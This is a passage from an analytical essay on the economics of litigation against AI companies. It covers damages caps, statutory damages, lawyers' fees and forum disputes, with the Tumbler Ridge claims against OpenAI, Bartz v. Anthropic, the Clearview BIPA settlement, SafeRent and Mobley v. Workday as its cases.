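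A judge in San Francisco might still apply BC law to the damages. The federal court will follow California's choice-of-law rules and apply the law of whichever place's policy would suffer more if its law were set aside. *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) favours the families. California's Supreme Court refused to apply Mexico's limit on damages to the death of a Mexican man in California, because Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants from its own citizens. BC likewise has no interest in protecting OpenAI. Rice himself suggests that Canada may restrain damages partly to spare public funds, which are not at stake here. But the accident in *Hurtado* happened in California. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), the same court applied an Oklahoma law that barred a man's asbestos claim, mainly because he had been exposed in Oklahoma. The families will have to persuade the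 judge that OpenAI's decision in San Francisco matters more than where the children died.

### Why the lawyers chose California

The families' lawyers have named the Canadian ceiling on damages, the low punitive awards and the Family Compensation Act as reasons for filing in the United States. Edelson has also said that OpenAI tried to slow down earlier cases and that this one will move faster where the witnesses are. He says the main aim is to make OpenAI take a dangerous product off the market, and that he wants a jury to send the company a message.

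BC's attorney general, Niki Sharma, gave a different reason for the province's suit. She said OpenAI made its decision in the United States, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

The lawyers haven't publicly given the costs rules as a reason, but they also favour suing in California. Edelson works on contingency, and under the American rule a family that loses doesn't have to pay OpenAI's legal fees. In BC, the family could have to pay part of them. Judges there usually award costs from a fixed tariff, well below what the winner spent, so the risk is smaller than if the loser paid the full amount. It could still frighten a family with one house and no insurance against having to pay the other side's costs.

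Pre-trial disclosure probably matters even more. Unlike the parents of a ChatGPT user who has died, the Tumbler Ridge families have no account to look through, and nobody outside OpenAI has published what the shooter wrote or how ChatGPT answered. Weichel reports that OpenAI refused to give the shooter's conversations to the BC government. A BC court could also order OpenAI to hand over relevant documents, but American rules make it easier to question several of the employees who argued about the account.

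### When lower damages make lawyers refuse

The Gebalas found lawyers willing to file in BC, which is some evidence that lower damages don't keep every claim out of court. But this was only one family's case, and theirs was the most valuable kind of claim under Canadian law. The other claims look much less valuable to a contingency firm.

As an illustration that ignores the exchange rate, suppose that proving what OpenAI did would cost a firm $8 million in either country, that the firm takes one third of any recovery and that it has a 20% chance of winning. The odds are low because the legal argument is difficult. As Colin Doyle, a professor at Loyola Law School, said in a comment to CBC News that LMU published, the legal system generally "disfavors" making a company answer for the independent acts of others. Suppose also that in BC one catastrophic injury claim would bring $15 million and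 the other 36 claims an average of $300,000, while in California all 37 would average $5 million.

| | Total if the claims succeed | Firm's fee | Expected fee at 20% | Result after $8 million in costs | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | $25.8 million | $8.6 million | $1.7 million | −$6.3 million | 93% |
| California | $185 million | $61.7 million | $12.3 million | +$4.3 million | 13% |

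If the BC firm also promised to pay a $1 million costs order after a defeat, its expected loss would grow by $800,000. That is a serious cost, but most of the difference between BC and California comes from the damages. Halving the cost of a BC trial would help, but the firm would still need a 47% chance of winning, without counting any costs order.

Research from Texas suggests that lawyers do make this sort of calculation. In 2003 the state capped damages for pain, suffering and similar losses in medical malpractice cases at $250,000 from doctors, with up to $500,000 more from hospitals and other institutions. It did not cap compensation for lost earnings or medical bills. Stephen Daniels and Joanne Martin, researchers at the American Bar Foundation, surveyed Texas plaintiffs' lawyers around 2000 and again in 2006, and interviewed lawyers at length. They found many had cut back on malpractice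 cases or stopped taking them. The lawyers were especially wary of representing children, retired people and others with no lost wages to claim.

A lawyer's one-third share of $250,000 is about $83,000. If medical experts and other preparation cost $100,000, a lawyer suing only a doctor over the death of a retired person would lose money even if certain to win. A similar death could still be worth a lawsuit if the victim were a well-paid 40-year-old surgeon.

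The Texas evidence has some weaknesses. Plaintiffs' lawyers had opposed the limit on damages and had a reason to describe its effects as severe. The 2003 law also made malpractice cases costlier to start by requiring an early expert report, and some of the cases that lawyers dropped may have been weak. But the limit explains lawyers' reluctance to represent people without earnings better than these factors do, because an expert report costs about the same whoever the patient was.

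BC's wrongful death law treats victims unequally in a similar way. The BC Wrongful Death Law Reform Society, which campaigns to change the law, complains that relatives can in effect recover damages only for breadwinners, according to Mach. A company whose product contributed to the deaths of several children in BC might therefore owe less than one whose product contributed to the death of a single highly paid adult. Few lawyers could afford to prove the company's fault in the children's cases.

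### Whether the cases can stay in California

OpenAI wants the American court to send the claims back to Canada. It relies on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a US court dismiss a case that another country's courts could hear much more conveniently. The defendant must first show that the other court is available and offers an adequate remedy. The judge then considers practical matters, such as where the witnesses live, and public ones, such as which community has more at stake.

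The leading case, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), arose from a plane crash in Scotland. The victims' Scottish relatives sued the American manufacturers in the United States because American law was more generous. The Supreme Court allowed the dismissal, holding that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local claimant's. It also held that less favorable foreign law should normally carry little weight unless the remedy abroad is so poor that it is "no remedy at all".

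OpenAI argues that the victims, police officers, mental health providers and school officials are in BC, where a California court cannot subpoena them, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). By 18 September, it had filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in Canada. It also argues that BC's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating local companies (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

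This argument is stronger on causation than on fault. The province alleges in its complaint that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting. To test that, a court needs to know what the police would have done, and the people who can answer are in BC. The evidence on whether OpenAI was careless comes largely from its employees and records in San Francisco. Either court could seek the other country's help in getting evidence. Under a US federal statute, for example, people suing in BC can ask an American judge to order a company in California to produce evidence.

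The Vancouver firm declined to comment on the motions, and no ruling on them appears to have become public by early December 2026. The firm's lawyers' earlier statements suggest that they would stress OpenAI's presence in San Francisco. The province's suit also helps them, because OpenAI says that BC has the greater interest in holding the trial, yet BC's government has chosen to sue in California.

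OpenAI took the opposite position earlier, when Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario for copyright infringement. It said that the case belonged in an American court because the company wasn't located in Ontario and had trained its models elsewhere. Castanet's *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* reports that the Ontario court disagreed and kept the case. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since one concerned the court's power to hear a claim and the other concerns convenience. American judges often dismiss a case only if the defendant agrees to accept the foreign court's authority, so that the defendant can't contest it later.

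That promise would do little for parents whose claims are worth less than they cost to bring. In *Gonzalez v. Chrysler* (2002), a Mexican father sued after an airbag killed his three-year-old son in Mexico. He told the federal appeals court that covers Texas that Mexican law limited damages for the child's death to about $2,500, so nobody could afford to sue there. The court accepted that suing in Mexico might make no economic sense, but still held that Mexico was an adequate forum. The ruling doesn't bind judges in California. If the judge there took the same view, Gebala could probably return to the BC courts with a contingency lawyer, but the parents of the children who died would have to find someone willing to pay for a case almost certain to lose money.

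## Pirated books and scraped faces: class actions built on fixed sums per violation

The Tumbler Ridge parents' claims are worth little in BC because damages there for a child's death are based mainly on lost income. Some American statutes instead provide for statutory damages, a sum fixed by law for each violation, which the defendant owes even if nobody can prove what the claimant lost. Under the US Copyright Act, a court can award $750 to $30,000 for each work copied, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) sets $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

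A fixed sum per violation can make claims that are too small to bring individually a good investment for a law firm. If a statute replaces a loss of $15 with a payment of $750, the lawyer's expected fee in a class action rises fiftyfold. The lawyer also avoids the cost of proving each person's loss, and the judge has one less reason to reject the class action.

### Half a million pirated books

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in federal court in San Francisco. Publishers Weekly's *Authors v. Anthropic Copyright Piracy Lawsuit Speeds Ahead* (2025) reports that their lawyers alleged Anthropic had copied about seven million books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two websites that distribute pirated copies.

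In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, and that Anthropic could also scan print books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* ranks this split ruling among the most consequential AI copyright decisions so far. The authors had lost on the new question, whether a company may train a model on their work, and were left with a piracy claim that would have been much the same if Anthropic had never built an AI system.

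The piracy claim was worth pursuing only because of statutory damages. The class that eventually settled held rights in 482,460 works. If each pirated copy had replaced the sale of one $15 book, the class would have lost about $7.2 million, and a quarter of that for the lawyers would have been $1.8 million. They spent $2.6 million on experts, document hosting and other expenses alone, so they would have lost money even if they had been certain to win. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $362 million, and the lawyers' quarter would be about $90 million.

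An author suing alone would still have struggled. A third of $750 is $250, which would pay for less than half an hour with the class's lawyers, whose rates started at $550 an hour. The Copyright Act lets a judge order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, which might make a single claim viable, but an author who lost would risk owing part of Anthropic's fees.

The class left out most of the downloaded files. It covered only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and were registered with the US Copyright Office by the deadline for statutory damages. Owners can claim these damages only if they registered the work before the infringement or within three months of publication. The class definition also required registration within five years of publication, because courts presume that the facts in a registration certificate are true if the work was registered within that time.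 The lawyers could then match book numbers to registrations by computer instead of proving who owned each book.

Some of the seven million files were presumably duplicates, but many authors and publishers were left out of the class because they had not registered their copyrights. Garzanti, Longanesi and other Italian publishers were among those who asked the court to widen the class. The court refused, noting that owners outside the class keep their claims. Without statutory damages, however, a claim over one pirated copy may be worth little more than the price of the book.

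Alsup allowed the class action in July 2025. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review that decision, arguing that it put "inordinate pressure" on the company to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). The pressure was real. At $15,000 a work, about the middle of the ordinary range, the class would have won $7.2 billion. Even a one in five chance of that verdict meant an expected loss of about $1.4 billion. But the claim was also strong, because Alsup had already rejected Anthropic's fair use defence for the pirated library.

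The two sides agreed on $1.5 billion in August 2025, before the Ninth Circuit acted on the request. Some authors objected that about $3,000 a work was far too little when the maximum was $150,000. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement in July 2026. She answered in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the authors could have lost at trial or on appeal. Even a multibillion-dollar award would have been at risk, because courts may find that an enormous total for small individual losses violates the constitutional right to due process.

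Rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026, and the owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out on time. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) puts the first payment at about $2,203 a work and reports that Anthropic's stock market listing made the rest due within 30 days. This implies a total of about $3,150 a work, which authors and publishers divide. The total is above $3,000 even after legal fees, largely because about 9% of the works were unclaimed.

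Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. The authors gave up claims over past copying but can still sue over Claude's output or future conduct. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

### How the judge set the lawyers' fee

The lawyers' fee comes out of the $1.5 billion, which reduces what the authors receive. The settlement agreement capped the fee request at 25% of the fund. Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey, the two firms the court appointed to represent the class, first asked for 20%, or $300 million. In March 2026, after the court raised concerns, they reduced this to 12.5%, or $187.5 million, according to Bricker Graydon's *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants* (2026).

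A federal judge can set such a fee as a percentage of the fund or start from the lodestar, which is reasonable hours multiplied by reasonable hourly rates. Judges in the Ninth Circuit treat 25% as the normal percentage. In very large settlements, the appeals court tells them to reduce the percentage or use the lodestar if 25% would be a windfall for the hours worked.

Martínez-Olguín used the lodestar, which is the hours worked multiplied by hourly rates. The two firms reported 22,490.6 hours up to 1 December 2025 and projected another 11,891 up to February 2027, for a total of 34,381.6. At rates of $550 to $2,250 an hour, the lodestar was $27,082,963, or about $788 an hour on average. Judges can then apply a multiplier that reflects the result, the quality and difficulty of the work, and the risk the lawyers took of earning nothing.

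| | Fee | Share of fund | Multiple of lodestar | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in the agreement | $375 million | 25% | 13.8 | $10,907 |
| First request | $300 million | 20% | 11.1 | $8,726 |
| Second request | $187.5 million | 12.5% | 6.9 | $5,453 |
| Award | $101,561,111 | 6.8% | 3.75 | $2,954 |

At a hearing in May, the judge had asked the lawyers for the three best Ninth Circuit cases supporting the size of their request, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026). In her order, she noted that lodestar multipliers in that circuit generally range from 1 to 4. She compared the requested 6.92 with 1.99 in a Facebook privacy case and 2.5 in a case against technology companies over their employees' pay. She also cited a multiplier of 5.5, but the lawyers in that case had gone to trial and defended the class in two appeals.

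The judge chose 3.75 and ordered that 10% of the fee stay in the fund until the lawyers account for their final hours. If they work less than they projected, she can withhold some or all of it. She also cut the payments to the three lead plaintiffs from the requested $50,000 each to $15,000. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that $15,000 is worth about five hours of their lawyers' time.

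### Whether a firm would take the next new kind of case

Martínez-Olguín thought, with good reason, that 12.5% of such a large fund would be a windfall. The fund was so large mainly because Anthropic had copied so many registered books and Congress had set minimum damages for each. A class with twice as many books would need more letters and claim forms, but far less than twice the legal argument. The money also belonged to the authors, and reducing the fee from $187.5 million to $101.6 million left them another $86 million, or about $195 for each work claimed. The lawyers still earned almost four times their usual rates without having to try the case.

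The best argument for a higher fee is that judges set fees only in cases that lawyers have won, so those fees also have to cover the cases they lose. With a multiplier of 3.75, a firm that spends the same amount on every case has to win about 27% of them to earn its normal rates overall. With the 6.92 that the lawyers requested, it would have to win only about 14%. Many novel claims probably have less than a 27% chance of success.

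But firms usually spend less on the cases they lose, because judges dismiss many of them early. The table shows what a firm would gain or lose on ten novel cases if it won two as large as *Bartz* and spent $27.1 million of lawyers' time on each win, with its time valued at full hourly rates.

| Time spent on each of the eight losing cases | Fee of $101.6 million per win | Fee of $187.5 million per win |
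|---|---|---|
| $27.1 million | −$68 million | +$104 million |
| $5 million | +$109 million | +$281 million |

A fee like the one in *Bartz* is enough to make novel claims worth bringing if they would fail early, but not if a firm may lose them only after a long trial. *Bartz* itself became less risky towards the end. About a third of the hours in the lodestar had yet to be worked in December 2025, when the settlement was already in place. If those hours had been paid at ordinary rates, the rest of the fee would have been about 5.2 times the usual rates for the earlier hours. A firm deciding whether to bring a similar case would probably find that multiple attractive.

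The judge's method of calculating the fee may be a bigger problem than the amount. Under a 12.5% fee, lawyers who hold out for $2 billion instead of $1.5 billion earn another $62.5 million. Under a lodestar award, the extra $500 million raises their pay only if it persuades the judge to raise the multiplier. A lodestar award also gives them a reason to work more hours than the case needs. The judge wrote that uncovering the full extent of the wrongdoing did not justify a percentage fee, because class lawyers are expected to do that anyway. A firm that could settle early on the known violations might therefore gain little by looking for more.

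Two other firms received nothing because Martínez-Olguín refused to pay lawyers whom the court had not appointed. Edelson, which also leads many of the chatbot cases, and the copyright firm Oppenheim + Zebrak had joined in August 2025 to represent publishers' interests. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, reports that the two firms appealed just before the 19 August deadline. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) reports two notices of appeal, both challenging only the fees.

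The Ninth Circuit often takes a year or more to decide an appeal, and no ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026) reads the settlement agreement as allowing payments to authors during an appeal that concerns only fees. The November payment schedule is consistent with that reading. If the appeals fail, firms will have less reason to join a large class action unless the judge appoints them first.

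### A share of the company instead of cash

Anthropic could afford its settlement, but Clearview AI, a much smaller company, faced potential liability far greater than its value. Clearview collects photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to record the geometry of each face. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other photographs of that person. After The New York Times exposed the business in January 2020, people filed class actions in Illinois and New York, and eleven cases ended up together in a federal court in Chicago.

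Few of these people could have shown that Clearview cost them any money, but those in Illinois could claim BIPA's fixed sums. Facebook had already settled BIPA claims for $650 million and Google for $100 million. Clearview was worth only about $225 million in January 2024. At $1,000 per person, its entire value would have covered 225,000 people, fewer than 2% of the population of Illinois.

The first settlement talks failed in 2022 because Clearview could not make a large cash payment. The appeals court's opinion on the later settlement, *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), cites the mediator's view that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The lawyers instead negotiated a payment equal to 23% of the company's value, then worth about $52 million, which the class would receive if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed official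 could also sell the class's stake or, until September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.

The lawyers would be paid only when the class was. They could take up to 39.1% of the fund, or roughly $20 million, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles BIPA lawsuit, plaintiffs take 23% of company*. That share is much larger than the 6.8% in *Bartz*, but the fund is far smaller and might never pay anything.

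Each person in Illinois would get ten shares of the settlement money. Each person in California, New York and Virginia would get five, because their states' laws gave them weaker claims than people in Illinois had, and everyone else would get one. Clearview had done much the same thing to all of them, so the shares differed mainly because of state laws, which legislatures had often passed long before Clearview existed.

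None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the Clearview settlement, so the lead lawyers replaced them with four new ones. Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024) reports that 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed it. Two class members who later appealed argued that the settlement did nothing to stop Clearview's business and would pay victims more if the company went on to invade more people's privacy. Supporters replied that a trial might bankrupt Clearview and leave the class with nothing. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had barred the company from giving private customers access to its database except in compliance with BIPA.

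The trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, overturned the approval on 13 July 2026. It accepted both the stake in the company and the lack of an order limiting Clearview's business, but objected that nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share each. As Hamilton explains, one share might fairly reflect their weaker claims, but the court could not tell without someone to argue for them. The case went back to the trial court, and no replacement settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026, almost seven years after the first suits.

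Illinois amended BIPA in August 2024 to limit what companies can owe. The state's supreme court had held in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that each scan of the same person could be a separate violation. The restaurant chain, which used workers' fingerprints to control access to computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 people. Under the amendment, repeated collection of the same person's data by the same method counts as one violation. Federal judges in Illinois at first disagreed about whether the amendment applied to pending cases.

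The amendment makes the most difference where a company scans a few people many times. Suppose 50 workers each scan a fingerprint twice a day for 250 days. At $1,000 a scan, their employer could have owed $25 million under the 2023 ruling. It would now owe $50,000 for the collection, and a lawyer's one-third fee would be less than $17,000. The lawyer would have to rely instead on the part of BIPA that lets the winner recover legal fees. The amendment matters less in a case like Clearview's, where even one violation per person adds up to billions of dollars.

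### When a fixed sum is not enough

Claimants seeking statutory damages don't have to prove how much they lost, but in federal court they must still show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Congress cannot remove this requirement by giving people a right to a fixed sum.

TransUnion, a credit reporting company, offered businesses a service that flagged people whose names matched a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it wrongly flagged thousands of people. A car dealer saw one of these false alerts and refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez. He sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people under a federal law that sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, most of it in punitive damages.

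The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 of them could sue over the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. For the other 6,332 people, the evidence showed only that the company had a misleading alert in its own files. The majority held that this was not a concrete injury, and that the risk that TransUnion would later send out the alert did not entitle them to damages. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that violating a personal right created by Congress should be enough to let someone sue.

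The ruling can make a large AI case too small to fund. Suppose a company uses a language model to write profiles of borrowers, and 100,000 of the profiles include a false criminal record. The company has sent 2,000 of these to lenders. At $1,000 each, the claims would be worth $100 million if everyone could sue, and a lawyer who receives a quarter would earn $25 million. If only the 2,000 can sue, the fee falls to $500,000, and the lawyer also has to find out which profiles the company sent.

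State courts don't have to follow this rule. In a separate case against Clearview, Illinois residents deliberately claimed only that the company had broken BIPA, without alleging any further injury. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI biometric data privacy suit sent back to state court* reports that the Seventh Circuit agreed their case belonged in state court. Illinois courts allow such claims, but going to state court helps only if a statute provides a fixed sum and the state's courts don't require a further injury. Someone whose medical history ends up in a training set often has no such statute. They would usually have to prove an actual loss, which may be too small or too hard to trace for any lawyer to take the case.

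## Hiring and tenant-screening algorithms: defendants who pay the winner's lawyers

American civil rights laws normally require a company that loses to pay the claimant's lawyers as well as any damages. This makes small claims worth bringing even though most of these laws set no fixed sum per violation. The rule matters when software ranks job applicants or scores prospective tenants, because a rejected person may have lost only a few thousand dollars.

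Suits over such software usually allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice looks neutral but shuts out one group more than others without a good enough reason. The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. However, under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, someone who proves only disparate impact can recover lost pay but not damages for distress or punitive damages.

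### A tenant score that ignored rent vouchers

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women in Massachusetts, had housing vouchers, so a public agency paid most of their rent. SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score between 200 and 800 for each applicant. According to Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the score relied heavily on credit history and eviction records and did not account for vouchers. A tenant whose rent was largely guaranteed could therefore be rated a bad risk.

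In May 2022 the two women sued SafeRent and a property manager that used its scores. They sued on behalf of two opt-out classes: voucher holders who had been refused housing in Massachusetts because of their score, and Black and Hispanic voucher holders in the same position. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley dismissed a consumer protection claim but let the discrimination claims go ahead. She rejected SafeRent's argument that the Fair Housing Act didn't apply to it, which made it possible to sue the company that built the score as well as the landlords who relied on it.

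SafeRent settled in March 2024 without admitting fault. It agreed to pay up to $1.175 million to the class and $1.1 million for the lawyers' fees and expenses. For at least five years, it may not give landlords "approve" or "decline" recommendations on voucher holders unless civil rights experts have validated the scoring model.

### What a lawyer can earn from a small claim

Most civil rights fee clauses let a court award fees to the "prevailing party", which could mean either side, but the Supreme Court read them as one-way fee-shifting. In *Newman v. Piggie Park* (1968), the Court held that a winning claimant should ordinarily recover fees. In *Christiansburg Garment v. EEOC* (1978), it held that a winning defendant can recover them only if the claim was "frivolous, unreasonable, or without foundation", and warned judges not to assume this just because the claimant lost. Someone with a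 plausible but untested claim about an algorithm therefore risks some court costs but not the company's legal bill. The federal age discrimination law has a separate fee clause with much the same effect.

The fee can be much larger than the damages. In *City of Riverside v. Rivera* (1986), people whose party the police had unlawfully broken up won $33,350, and the Supreme Court upheld a fee of about $245,000.

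Suppose a faulty score costs a tenant $3,000 in extra rent. Proving it takes 500 hours of legal work, worth $150,000 at a market rate of $300 an hour, and the chance of winning is 60%. The table compares a non-profit whose lawyers cost it $120 an hour with a private firm that could sell the same 500 hours to other clients.

| How the lawyer gets paid | Expected fee | Private firm | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
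| One third of the damages | $600 | −$149,400 | −$59,400 |
| The losing defendant pays | $90,000 | −$60,000 | +$30,000 |

The non-profit comes out ahead because *Blum v. Stenson* (1984) entitles even legal aid lawyers on modest salaries to market rates. The private firm still loses money because it earns only its normal rates when it wins and nothing when it loses. In *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to let judges raise a fee under these statutes to reward the lawyer for risking a loss, partly because such a bonus would give lawyers as much reason to bring weak claims as strong ones. That concern is reasonable for claims that deserve to fail, but the rule also discourages claims whose only weakness is that nobody has tried them before. The lawyers in *Bartz* could receive 3.75 times their usual rates because their fee came out of the authors' settlement fund,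 where the *Dague* rule doesn't apply.

According to the *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024), two of the three organisations that represented the class in SafeRent were non-profits. The third was Cohen Milstein, a private class action firm. Kelley approved a fee of $1,077,548 in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Attorneys' Fees and Costs* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024), noting that the case had taken two years and raised new legal issues. Jurimatic's *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al* puts the lawyers' lodestar, which is their hours billed at their usual rates, at $1,525,744. They therefore received about 71% of their usual rates for a case they had in effect won. If SafeRent had instead paid the same total into a class fund and the lawyers had taken a quarter of it, they would have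 received about 37%.

### A hiring suit that outgrew its lawyers

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software. In February 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that its tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. Other plaintiffs have since joined him and added claims of sex discrimination. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) reports that all of Mobley's applications failed and that some plaintiffs received rejections within hours.

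Workday says its tools assess qualifications and that employers make the decisions. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the allegation that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims proceed. In 2024 she held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed part of their hiring to its software.

Federal age discrimination law allows only an opt-in group suit, called a collective action, while the race, sex and disability claims can go ahead as an opt-out class action if Lin agrees. Courts usually assess a collective action twice, as the law firm DWT (2025) explains. They first decide whether to invite people to join, then look much more closely after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Lin approved the first step in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined, though Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 alone. The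 online form for joining asked for every employer to which a person had applied through Workday since September 2020, which many job seekers couldn't provide.

By January 2026 Lin doubted that Mobley's lawyers could handle a case of this size. She wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that they had sent no subpoenas to employers, despite having had a list of Workday's customers for three months, and that they seemed not to have opened whole volumes of documents. She asked whether they "intend to invest the resources required". According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026), the lawyers denied unreasonable delay and said that the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a large organisation for older Americans, was among those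 in talks to join them.

Even with fee-shifting, Mobley's lawyers have to fund the case until they win. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, guesses that Workday's strategy is to fight everything and delay. Under one-way fee-shifting, that strategy is expensive for a company that loses, because it has to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for the time they spent responding to its motions. It can still work if the plaintiffs' side runs out of money first. Bussing thinks this is unlikely, because by March many firms were working for the plaintiffs.

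The plaintiffs have won most of the rulings since then. In March Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately. In June she allowed claims under California's own discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. The California claims could matter a good deal to the lawyers, because California courts can raise a fee to reflect the risk of losing. In *Mangold v. California Public Utilities Commission* (1995), a federal appeals court approved such an increase for employees who had won under both federal and state age discrimination law.

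The plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the class in September 2026. On 10 November Workday opposed certification and asked her to decertify the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Almost four years after Mobley sued, nobody has recovered any damages or legal fees.

Mobley can't expect much help from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the job discrimination laws, filed a brief supporting him, but it had never brought an AI case of its own, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In September 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, the EEOC told its staff to close all disparate impact investigations. Individuals can still sue, so enforcement of federal disparate impact law on hiring now depends heavily on whether private lawyers and non-profits can afford to bring cases.

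### Changing the software before judgment

A claimant can get everything they asked for and still not recover their legal fees from the defendant. In *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001), a company that ran care homes challenged a state rule under the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The state repealed the rule, which ended the case. Until then, most appeals courts had awarded fees when a suit prompted a change like this. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a claimant must win a judgment or a court-ordered settlement to recover fees.

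This is a serious gap for claims about software, because a company can replace a scoring model far more quickly than a state can repeal a law. Suppose a non-profit spends $800,000 of lawyers' time seeking an order to stop a landlord from using a biased score. If the landlord switches to another product a week before judgment and the judge finds the case moot, the non-profit recovers none of its fees. The majority in *Buckhannon* thought defendants would rarely manage this, since a claim for damages survives any change in their behaviour. That protects Mobley's lawyers, who are also seeking money, but not lawyers whose clients can't prove a loss and mainly want the system fixed.

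Under *Lackey v. Stinnie*, the 2025 ruling on the Virginia drivers' licences, winning a preliminary order is not enough to recover legal fees. If a judge blocks a landlord from using the score while a family's case continues, and the landlord then drops the score, the family's lawyer may still get no fee.

Under *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986), a defendant can also offer the client a good settlement on condition that the lawyer waives any claim to fees. The lawyer has to put the client's interests first, so such an offer is hard to refuse. State law can close some of these gaps. In *Tipton-Whittingham v. City of Los Angeles* (2004), a discrimination suit, California's supreme court kept the catalyst rule for fees under state law, which gives the *Mobley* plaintiffs another reason to value their California claims.

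### One algorithm instead of thousands of managers

Fee-shifting makes an individual claim more attractive, but a claim that requires millions of dollars of expert work usually still needs a group of claimants. To bring a class action, the claimants must share at least one question whose answer helps decide everyone's case. If they want damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones.

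In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. Wal-Mart had left most of those decisions to local managers, and the Supreme Court found nothing that connected the managers' reasons, so the women could not sue as a class. If Wal-Mart had ranked every candidate with one model, an expert could have tested that model once, and the result would have been relevant to every woman it ranked.

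Lin accepted a version of this argument at the first stage in *Mobley*. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, she treated Workday's alleged use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a unified policy. She also did not see the size of the group as an obstacle, writing that "widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (quoted by Fisher Phillips).

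Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises filings in which Workday now argues that no single algorithm exists. According to Workday, the plaintiffs challenge three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and each employer decides whether to enable them and how to configure them. The plaintiffs' declarations cover about 600 employers. Workday says that only 112 of these had enabled any of the three features, yet applicants describe the same rejections and silence from employers that had enabled them and employers that had not. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

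The point about the 112 employers is damaging, because if people were treated the same where the features were off, their rejections are poor evidence that the features caused anything. The argument about different settings is weaker, because Lin could divide the applicants by feature and leave out employers that never used one. A ranking model that is biased at one company might be biased at most of the others that use it, and one expert could test that. But whether recruiters ignored the ranking would still be a separate question for each job.

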